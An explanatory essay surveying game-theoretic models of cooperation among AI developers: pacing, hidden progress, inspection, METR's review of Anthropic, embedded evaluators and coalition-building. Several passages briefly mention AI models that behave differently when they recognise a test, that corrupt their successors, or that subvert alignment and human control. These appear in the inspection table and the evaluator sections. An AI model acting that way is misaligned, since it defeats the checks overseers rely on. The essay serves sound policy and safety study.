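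A firm using the racing strategy always moves at full speed, while the speed of a firm using the pacing strategy depends on where both firms stand. Under pacing, firms that are level race up to the safety line and then advance along it at speed g. If they are above the line, they pause until safety research catches up, unless the wait would be so long that racing is worth more. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait for it.

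The three regions of hazard come from comparing profit growth with the hazard. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the line. If two level firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but they also face the hazard. Both therefore prefer racing together to pacing together if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).

Now consider a leader on the safety line whose rival will race no matter what. By moving at the safe speed for a while, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it equally either way. Slowing down is worth this only if λ is above (1 − g)α. One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which gives these regions:

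| Hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Race, but not pace permanently |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either race or pace |
| Above 1 | Pace, but not always race |

If the hazard rises with distance from the line, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line equally valuable. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount profits at a rate of 3. Pacing from a level start is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.34 for racing.

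A leader that pauses lets its rival catch up, so it needs something in return. The follower adds no danger by racing to catch up, because the danger depends only on the leading capability. Once both firms are at the line, both are better off pacing, so a leader that expects this trades its lead for a permanently safe market. If it instead expects the rival to race past it, it gains only a short period of safety. At intermediate hazards, either expectation can be correct, so one firm cannot bring about the better equilibrium just by slowing down.

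Even under the pacing strategy, the leader may race forever if safety research is far behind, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while existing systems remained dangerous. From some other positions, it races a little further before it stops.

Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms remember past defections and use grim trigger, in which any departure from pacing leads to permanent racing. As long as the hazard stays low enough for that threat to be credible, it sustains permanent pacing under the same condition, that pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. With a constant hazard, this condition does not depend on how patient the firms are, because a rival that sees everything responds at once and leaves a defector no period of easy gains. If the hazard rises with distance from the line, patience helps, because the worst danger in a race comes later.

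Memory can also support outcomes that are more profitable but less safe. For some parameter values, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

Faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower hazards but does not guarantee it. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

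### How hidden progress weakens pacing

AI companies have more capable systems internally than the public can see. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag, L, between building a system and deploying it. A system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. A firm that races in secret can therefore build a lasting lead of (1 − g)L before its rival's response has any effect.

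The longest lag at which pacing can survive depends on the danger. The table applies the paper's formula to the example above, with a constant hazard. Time is in the model's units, so the comparison between rows matters more than the numbers themselves. The last column shows how much a cheat's lead would raise its profits above what it would earn by pacing, if the lag were at its limit.

| Hazard | Longest lag | Profit gain from the lead |
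| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

At a hazard of 1 or more, firms can sustain pacing without threats, however long the lag is, by each pacing regardless of what has happened. Below a hazard of 1, pacing relies on the threat of a race, which deters less the later the race would start. With any lag, though, joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium, even when the hazard is high. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

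In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. Only further development can cause a disaster, so the risk ends when both firms stop. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, because a firm that stops will lose too much before its rival finds out and follows. In one example, this requires news to take on average 15 times as long to arrive as a disaster would.

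When news travels quickly, a firm may also be tempted to keep going until it sees its rival stop. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational and would ever stop. If news takes longer than about 2.3 times the average wait for a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms both stop immediately. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 times that wait, a firm would rather check on its rival before stopping, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about 0.6 times that wait, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

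Some assumptions of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* make cooperation look easier than it may be. The paper assumes that a firm can pause for free, keep earning from its existing systems and resume at full speed at any time. It also assumes that there are only two firms, so no third can race ahead while they wait for safety research, and that both know the hazard. On the other hand, the firms count only their own lost profits, and they would have more reason to pace if they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

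Another assumption is that safety research advances at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. In practice, a pause may speed it up by freeing computing power for safety work, or slow it down by leaving researchers without the newer systems they need to study.

### If superintelligence ends the game

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that retaliation cannot sustain a pause because superintelligence is an "absorbing" state, which nobody can leave once someone reaches it. The first actor to reach it could improve so quickly that its rivals would have to give up. The essay concludes that the folk theorem fails because it requires a positive probability that the game will continue forever.

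That requirement is too strong. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium in a game that is certain to end eventually, such as one where every round has an 80% chance of leading to another. The essay accepts in a footnote that random endings are harmless. The more serious complaint is that in this case a player chooses to end the game and profits from doing so, as the defector did in the calculation with a prize of 100.

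*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes a similar case by comparing AGI with overfishing and nuclear weapons. Countries that overfish can retaliate against each other every season, and none of them benefits from an empty sea. A nuclear power can absorb a first strike and still hit back, but a country may be unable to retaliate against a rival that controls a superintelligence. However, the essay also acknowledges that racing could make it harder to keep control of the superintelligence, in which case winning would be worth much less than it seems.

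Retaliation does not have to come after the victory to deter it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan treats a secret breakout from a pause as final unless the rival discovers it in time and restarts its own programme. In his example, a country gets 2.5 by keeping to the pause, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 if the rival restarts. It should therefore keep to the pause if its chance of being caught in time is at least

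(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

This is the fraction (T − R)/(T − P) again, with the chance of timely retaliation in place of the discount factor. At 32%, a country that tried to break out would still succeed 68% of the time. How inspectors could achieve such a chance is a separate problem, and it gets harder as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so the time a follower needs to catch a stopped leader falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two.

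The rival must also be willing to restart. In Gan's example, restarting is worth 1.0 to it and waiting 0.6, given a 40% chance of catastrophe when both race. If that chance were above about 53%, waiting would be better and the threat to restart would not be credible. A higher risk of catastrophe can therefore discourage retaliation as well as defection.

The risk of a shared disaster can deter defection even when retaliation is impossible. Suppose a defector is certain to reach superintelligence before anyone can respond, but superintelligence causes a disaster with probability q. With the earlier prize of 100, a discount factor of 0.9, and a disaster counted as 0, defecting is worth 5 + 90(1 − q). This is less than the 30 from cooperating when q is above 72%. If a disaster is counted as −100, as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 36%.

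Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the same conclusion at high hazards, where firms pace without any threat. It cannot be used to answer the objection at lower hazards, because it does not include decisive victory. A follower can always keep racing and earning, however far behind it is. At intermediate hazards, where hidden progress already limits pacing, a chance of winning outright would limit it further.

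The LessWrong essay claims that pausing is irrational however dangerous superintelligence might be. When probabilities are unknown, it recommends the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. It argues that an actor that pauses may end up permanently subordinate, while one that defects risks only sanctions or an attack if its rivals catch it. But this leaves out the possibility that the defector builds superintelligence and loses control of it. A commenter objected that AIs might be the only winners. If that outcome is included, the largest possible regret from defecting could be just as great as from pausing.

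The author agreed that winning would then be a gamble, but replied that a pause would still tempt the most reckless actors to defect. Such actors are a problem for any deterrent that relies on fear of disaster. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, a rival that estimates q at 10% expects 77 from defecting and 30 from cooperating, even if the true figure is 50%. Only the prospect of being caught in time could deter such a rival.

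## What rivals know about each other, and how restraint can be checked

Fudenberg and Koh found that firms have a harder time holding back together when they can't see each other's progress. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race to build the first AI, the danger was lowest when no team knew its own capability or its rivals'. Better information can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the competitors learn.

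A competitor might learn how capable a rival is, how safe its methods are, or whether it is keeping a promise to hold back. A leader that discovers a rival close behind may skip precautions to stay in front. If the leader learns that the rival has kept its promise, it has less to fear from keeping its own. If the rival has broken the promise, the leader can respond, and the prospect of that response makes an agreement enforceable.

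News about a rival's safety methods can make a player more or less likely to deploy first. In Tan's example of preemption, a player that trusted its own system more than its rival's would expect to lose 28 by deploying and 30 by letting the rival deploy, so it would deploy first. If it learned that the rival's system was as safe as its own, it would expect to lose only 20 by letting the rival go first, so it would wait. If it learned that the rival's system had only a 60% chance of being safe, it would expect to lose 40 by waiting and have even more reason to deploy first.

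### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. A state's performance, k, is still its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

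The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by 0.3 in performance wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20.

If both capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between them. The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from the model's payoffs when enmity is at its maximum, which makes losing as bad as a disaster.

| Decisiveness | Level rivals | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
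| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 67% | 52% | 19% |
| 20 | 90% | 59% | 14% |

When decisiveness, m, is above 2, evenly matched rivals choose a safety level of 2/m. At a decisiveness of 6, each takes only a third of the possible precautions, because skimping a little more would noticeably improve its chance of winning. A leader with a gap of 1 can maintain a safety level of about 0.95. When m is 2 or less, luck decides so much of the race that skimping gains little, and even evenly matched rivals choose complete safety.

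If each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states, and the worst case is that both are weak. This is less likely than the worst case when capabilities are public, which is two states of similar strength. With capabilities between 0 and 4, there is a 1.6% chance that both are below 0.5, but a 23% chance that they are within 0.5 of each other. Publicity can therefore be more dangerous than secrecy in a decisive race with high enmity.

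As luck matters more, the ranking reverses. Evenly matched rivals who can see each other become more careful quickly, because skimping no longer gains either of them much, while states that can't see each other adjust more slowly. In the paper's main illustration, with capabilities of up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the ranking reverses at a decisiveness of 6. A state that doesn't even know its own capability is always at least as careful as one that does.

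Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States began to put speed ahead of safety. AI developers who can predict what a larger training run will achieve are probably in a fairly decisive race too, although a new method could still disrupt it.

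The paper also gives four historical examples.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Inspection might have prevented that mistake. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

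These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the paper picks one case for each cell. In the model, disaster comes from careless development, but the missile and space races mostly produced larger arsenals and faster launches. South Africa also counts as a success only if the aim is to avoid a race, since inspectors enforcing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have wanted to find a programme like South Africa's.

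An extension of the model lets the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests. Suppose neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, enmity is at its maximum, capabilities range up to 2 and luck plays no part. Both states take full care if only the winner's precautions count, but if each state's precautions count for half, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%. Each state takes less care because its own precautions now do less to protect the prize it hopes to win.

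### What an inspector would have to see

A halt would be easier to check than pacing, because any large training run would break it. To check pacing, an inspector would have to judge whether companies are moving too fast, and no single measurement shows this.

| What the inspector observes | Possible evidence | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Chip counts, power use, records of training runs | Better methods, or a data centre that nobody declared |
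| Unreleased models | Test scores, and the date when staff first got each model | A hidden model, or one that behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Internal deployment | Usage records, and lists of who can use each model | Use outside the monitored systems |
| AI used in research | Activity logs, experiments run by AI agents, staff interviews | How much faster the research becomes |

Measuring a company's compute doesn't capture improvements in its methods. If these doubled what a unit of compute could achieve each year, a company that kept its compute constant for two years would end up with the equivalent of four times as much. Compute is still the most tempting thing to measure, because chips are physical and training uses a lot of power.

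Testing a finished model just before release comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. A misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor during that time. Apollo adds that safety also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment.

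Rival states are unlikely to give each other's inspectors free access to their laboratories. Proposals for verifying international AI agreements therefore combine several checks that fail in different ways, such as security features built into AI chips, separate devices that record what the chips are doing, and protection for whistleblowers. A state that disables one device could still be caught by the others or reported by its own staff. Much of this hardware is still unproven against a state determined to defeat it.

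Even imperfect checks can help. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is cheating, and inspectors catch 60% of cheats but wrongly accuse 10% of those who comply. A clean report lowers A's estimate to 10%, so A is 90% confident that B is complying, about the level a state needed in the earlier superintelligence example with an 11% chance of doom. An accusation raises A's estimate only to 60%, so if A retaliates at once, it will punish an innocent rival four times in ten. A second, independent check after an accusation could reduce such mistakes, but the extra time would benefit a real cheat.

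### What inspection gives away

An inspector who can tell whether a company is holding back has probably also learned ways to speed up development. Training records show which experiments worked, and test scores of unreleased models show how close the company is to its next product. If this information reaches a rival, it narrows the gap between them, which is dangerous in a decisive race. It also leaves a leader less time to pause. If a company could pause for six months without losing its lead, an inspection that gave its rival two months' worth of ideas would reduce that to four.

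These losses may be worth accepting. In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, keeping to the pause was worth 2.5 and the race after a discovered breakout was worth 1.0. If refusing inspection meant such a race, a country should accept inspection as long as it lost less than 1.5 by revealing secrets. In Gan's other model, companies that immediately published every discovery would have no reason to race, so leaks could even help. But that requires everyone to share everything, and a leak from an inspection may help only one rival.

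A neutral inspector can limit what inspection reveals by reporting only whether a company has kept its promise. The rival then learns what it needs to know about the company's conduct and as little as possible about its capability. But the rival has to trust the inspector, because it cannot check the evidence itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, showed how difficult this separation is. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. An inspector checking a promise to slow down would need to measure much the same thing, though METR was not checking such a promise. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving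 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, training metrics and information on computing power, but it could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models itself.

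METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Measure | Multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |
| Range that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 |
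| Growth in Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to compare, so it makes the result look more precise than it is. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the increase. The result applies to tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Not everyone on METR's team agreed on the estimate of two.

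METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but considered this very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of a doubling in the rate of progress. This is a serious problem for any agreement that relies on counting chips, because an inspector who watched only for a jump in training compute could have missed the doubling.

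Watching product launches would not have been enough either. The public models could be read as showing a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more likely. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

Asking employees is a poor substitute for these records. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, far more than METR's estimate for the company. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in one of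 Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

If Anthropic had promised not to exceed 1.5 times its earlier rate of progress, the main estimate of 1.9 would suggest a breach. But the confidence interval for that estimate extends down to 1.5, and some other analyses put the rate below 1.5. Rivals would have to decide whether to retaliate on evidence that Anthropic could reasonably dispute. The comparison also used about a year of progress since October 2025, so a company could speed up for several months before such a measure revealed it, and the threat of retaliation weakens the longer this takes.

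Access allowed METR to correct Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, the company said publicly that the speedup was less than a factor of two. A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

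The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed this early warning threshold in July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra judged that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The reliability of a promise to act at a threshold depends on how well the threshold is measured, and here the company made the first measurement itself.

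Outsiders could not check most of METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to verify. METR was free to disclose where a redaction mattered and which findings depended on it. That is better than silent omission, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

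As a result, rivals learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving but got little of the evidence they would need to check the estimate. The estimate is information about capability, which can provoke a close competitor. Other forecasters took it seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, changed their forecasts within days and now expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of what had sped up its research could have sped up everyone else's. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any assessment, but suggested that Congress should obtain the full version, which would let someone other than METR check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

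### Evaluators inside the companies

A single eleven-week review cannot show whether a company keeps a promise afterwards. Amodei has called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff the employee-like access he had promised. Anthropic cannot veto their publications, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Evidence of pacing would include compute and training information, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as examples of what the company cannot share publicly.

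Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to publish that Anthropic had understated its acceleration is some evidence of independence, but does not answer the complaint about authority. Government supervisors inside a bank do not need the bank's permission to stay, whereas a company that planned to break a pacing promise could first end its evaluators' access. Rivals could treat that as a warning, but they would not know what the company was doing.

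OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access, but the pilot OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such a delay would add to the time it takes rivals to learn of a breach.

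The pilots are limited in scope. In one, Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another, in which a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or human control. Rivals could learn from this work how safe OpenAI's methods are, but neither pilot is designed to measure how fast OpenAI is moving.

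Apollo insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. By early December it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If Apollo had not had the right to say so, a rival might have mistaken an inconclusive assessment for one that found no problems.

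## Agreements among many competitors and promises that depend on others

Inspection can show whether competitors are keeping an agreement, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to join one. The more competitors there are, the more tempting it becomes to stay out and let the others hold back.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group usually fails to provide itself with a shared benefit, even if every member wants it. In a group of a thousand, each member gets about a thousandth of the benefit of its own contribution, and nobody notices if it contributes nothing. In a small group, one member may gain so much that it will provide the benefit by itself. Olson argued that large groups that do organise usually rely on "selective incentives", which are rewards that only contributors receive or penalties that only non-contributors suffer.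 For instance, a trade union may win higher wages for a whole workplace but offer insurance only to its members.

The economist Scott Barrett later proved a version of Olson's claim for a prisoner's dilemma with many countries. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation if nobody enforces their agreement. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many or 200 may be few enough.

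The political scientist Elinor Ostrom was more hopeful. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied people who shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. Some had managed these for centuries without dividing them up or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a villager could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Ostrom found eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet, but an AI race meets few of them.

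| Ostrom's condition | In an AI race |
| --- | --- |
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | The leading developers are easy to list, but others can enter |
| Rules that suit local conditions | A limit that suits this year's models may not suit next year's |
| Users help to set the rules | Companies could do this, but most people who share the danger have no say |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Some companies have let evaluators in, but can end their access |
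| Penalties that start small | The main penalty is to resume the race |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Rival states have no court for this that they all accept |
| Governments that let users organise | Antitrust law may get in the way |
| Several layers of organisation | Companies answer to governments, but no authority stands above the governments |

Villagers also share their pasture year after year, whereas a technology race may end for good once somebody wins.

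### How large a voluntary coalition can be

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what countries can achieve when no outside authority enforces their treaties. He concluded that treaties do little when many countries share the resource. In the standard version of this model, each of n identical actors chooses an amount of restraint, q. Restraint costs the actor (c/2)q², so each further unit costs more than the last. Every unit, whoever provides it, is worth b to every actor. If Q is everyone's total restraint, an actor's payoff is

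bQ − (c/2)q².

An actor outside the treaty counts only its own benefit, b, from each unit of restraint. It adds restraint until the cost of another unit, cq, equals b, so it chooses b/c. The k members of a coalition choose what is best for all of them together. Another unit from any member is worth kb to the coalition, so each member chooses kb/c.

If a member leaves, it cuts its own restraint to b/c, and each of the remaining members cuts its restraint to (k − 1)b/c. In units of b²/c, the payoffs are

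- from staying: k²/2 + n − k
- from leaving: (k − 1)² + (n − k + 1) − 1/2

Staying is at least as good as leaving when

k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0.

This is true only if k is between 1 and 3. A stable coalition, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, therefore has at most three members. The number of actors, n, cancels out, so the limit is the same for five actors as for two hundred. The table shows the case of ten actors with b = c = 1.

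| Members | Total restraint | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coalition | 10 | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

An actor that leaves the coalition of ten saves 49.5 in costs and loses only 18 in benefits, because total restraint falls only from 100 to 82. Several small coalitions can coexist, but this doesn't help much. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates that ten equal countries would form five pairs and that the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

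Three leading AI companies could all belong to a stable coalition, but each would be indifferent between staying and leaving, so any extra temptation could break it up. According to *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019), the largest stable coalition shrinks to two members if outsiders respond to its restraint by speeding up. Adding a simple contest, in which each unit of restraint gives rivals a fixed amount of expected prize money, leaves the limit at three but makes leaving a larger coalition more profitable.

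The model also assumes that members keep their promises. In the coalition of three, a member that secretly cut its restraint to an outsider's level would get 13.5 instead of 11.5. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues for this reason that a climate treaty has to enforce compliance as well as participation.

Larger coalitions can be stable under other assumptions, but they may not achieve much. A coalition that commits before outsiders choose can have more than three members, but it has a reason to restrain itself less because outsiders will then restrain themselves more, and the net gain is small. Large coalitions are also possible if the cost of a further unit of restraint rises steeply at first and then levels off. Members then increase their restraint enormously each time somebody joins, which makes joining worthwhile but means that they must do very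 little before the last few join. By the formula in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, ten countries could sustain a coalition of four in which each member did about 1.2% of what it would do if all ten joined. With 100 countries, a coalition of 23 could be stable while achieving practically nothing, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that an agreement restrains anyone.

### Making the deal void unless everyone joins

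A minimum-participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until a set number of actors have joined. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) finds that such thresholds allow many different agreements to enter into force, including one that every country joins. In the example with ten actors, suppose the treaty is void unless all ten sign. An actor that expects the other nine to sign then has a strong reason to sign too, because refusing would give it 9.5 instead of 50.

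A threshold of six can also work, because each of the six members knows that the deal would collapse if it left. But members would get 22 and the four outsiders 39.5, so every actor would rather stay out. The actors then face something like a game of chicken over who has to join.

If one actor refuses to join, the others may not want to carry out an all-or-nothing clause. The other nine would get 9.5 each by abandoning the deal and 41.5 each by going ahead without the holdout, and nothing stops them from signing a new treaty with a threshold of nine. The holdout would then get 81.5, so an actor should refuse if it thinks the others are more than about 56% likely to go ahead.

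But the nine would be tempted to leave their new coalition too. If it shrank to three members, the holdout would get only 15.5 and would regret refusing. Whether everyone signs therefore depends on what each actor expects to happen after a refusal.

The threat to abandon the deal may be more credible in an AI race than in climate policy. Nine countries that cut their emissions still benefit from a cooler climate if a tenth does nothing, whereas companies that pause could lose everything to one that keeps racing, so they may well prefer to resume the race. This makes the deal more likely to collapse if somebody does refuse, but it also makes the clause more effective at discouraging refusal.

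### Penalties for staying out

Members can also discourage actors from staying out by penalizing them. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of t on every outsider without reducing its own payoff. In units of b²/c, an actor that leaves a coalition of k gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 but loses (k − 1)t in penalties, so it will stay if t is at least (k − 3)/2. To keep everyone in, the penalty from each member must be at least 3.5 with ten actors and 48.5 with a hundred.

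Nordhaus proposed that members of his climate club keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and penalize non-members with a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from them. He modelled 15 regions, each acting in its own economic interest, and found that none would join without a tariff. If the agreed price was $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. An agreement that demands too much can therefore achieve less than a modest one. With medium tariffs, so few regions joined at $100 that the world's average carbon price ended up lower than with a $50 target.

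In one example, the other high-income countries have already joined and the agreed price is $25. Joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year without tariffs, but with a 4% tariff the country would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining.

Tariffs avoid a weakness of many other punishments, which hurt the actors that carry them out. Countries that dissolve a climate agreement to punish one defector all suffer from the extra emissions. In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it. But this assumes that outsiders don't retaliate with their own tariffs, and Nordhaus wants trade law changed to forbid such retaliation. Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

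A club of countries or companies that limited AI development would have to control something that outsiders wanted, such as advanced chips or access to customers, and outsiders would have to value it more than racing. In the American example, the tariffs change the trade-off between joining and staying out by $52.3 billion a year. A country that expected to gain more than that from staying out would accept the tariff, and a decisive lead in AI could be worth far more.

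An agreement can also break down over how to divide its gains. Nordhaus imagines three regions that have a surplus of 300 to divide by majority vote. They might start with 100 each, but two of them could then vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, so no division would last. A single carbon price leaves less room for such bargaining than separate targets do. A common limit on the speed of AI development might have the same advantage over a quota for each company.

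### Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

A conditional commitment is a binding promise to act in a certain way if, and only if, others do. One simple kind is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign it. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. If the mayor will start work only once everyone has agreed to help, nobody can free ride or waste effort on a dike that is too low. But the townspeople may still fail to build it. If it takes any trouble to go to the town hall and sign up, someone who expects a neighbour not to sign has no reason to go.

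Tabarrok's remedy is to pay a bonus to those who sign a contract if it fails. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, companies get 3 each if all pause and 1 each if all race. Suppose a sponsor offers a contract that binds every company to pause only if all of them sign. If any company refuses, the sponsor pays 0.1 to each company that signed. A company that signs gets either 3 or 1.1, while one that refuses gets 1. Signing is better whatever the others do, so they all sign and the sponsor pays nothing. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who pays $80 towards a public good worth $100 to them. Depending on what others do, the donor ends up either $20 better off or with the bonus.

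The contract works this well only when the threshold is the whole group. If the threshold is lower, just enough people sign to reach it, and the rest free ride. The sponsor also needs to know how much the good is worth to each person. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person's valuation is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A profit-maximising sponsor then sets the threshold at about half the group, and the contract succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. When it fails, the sponsor has to pay bonuses.

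A pause in AI development is an even harder case, because one company that privately prefers racing could block the whole contract, and the others might sign only to collect the bonus. For ordinary public goods, Tabarrok (2026), in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, reports that refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments conducted with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas.

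### Matching offers and the commitment folk theorem

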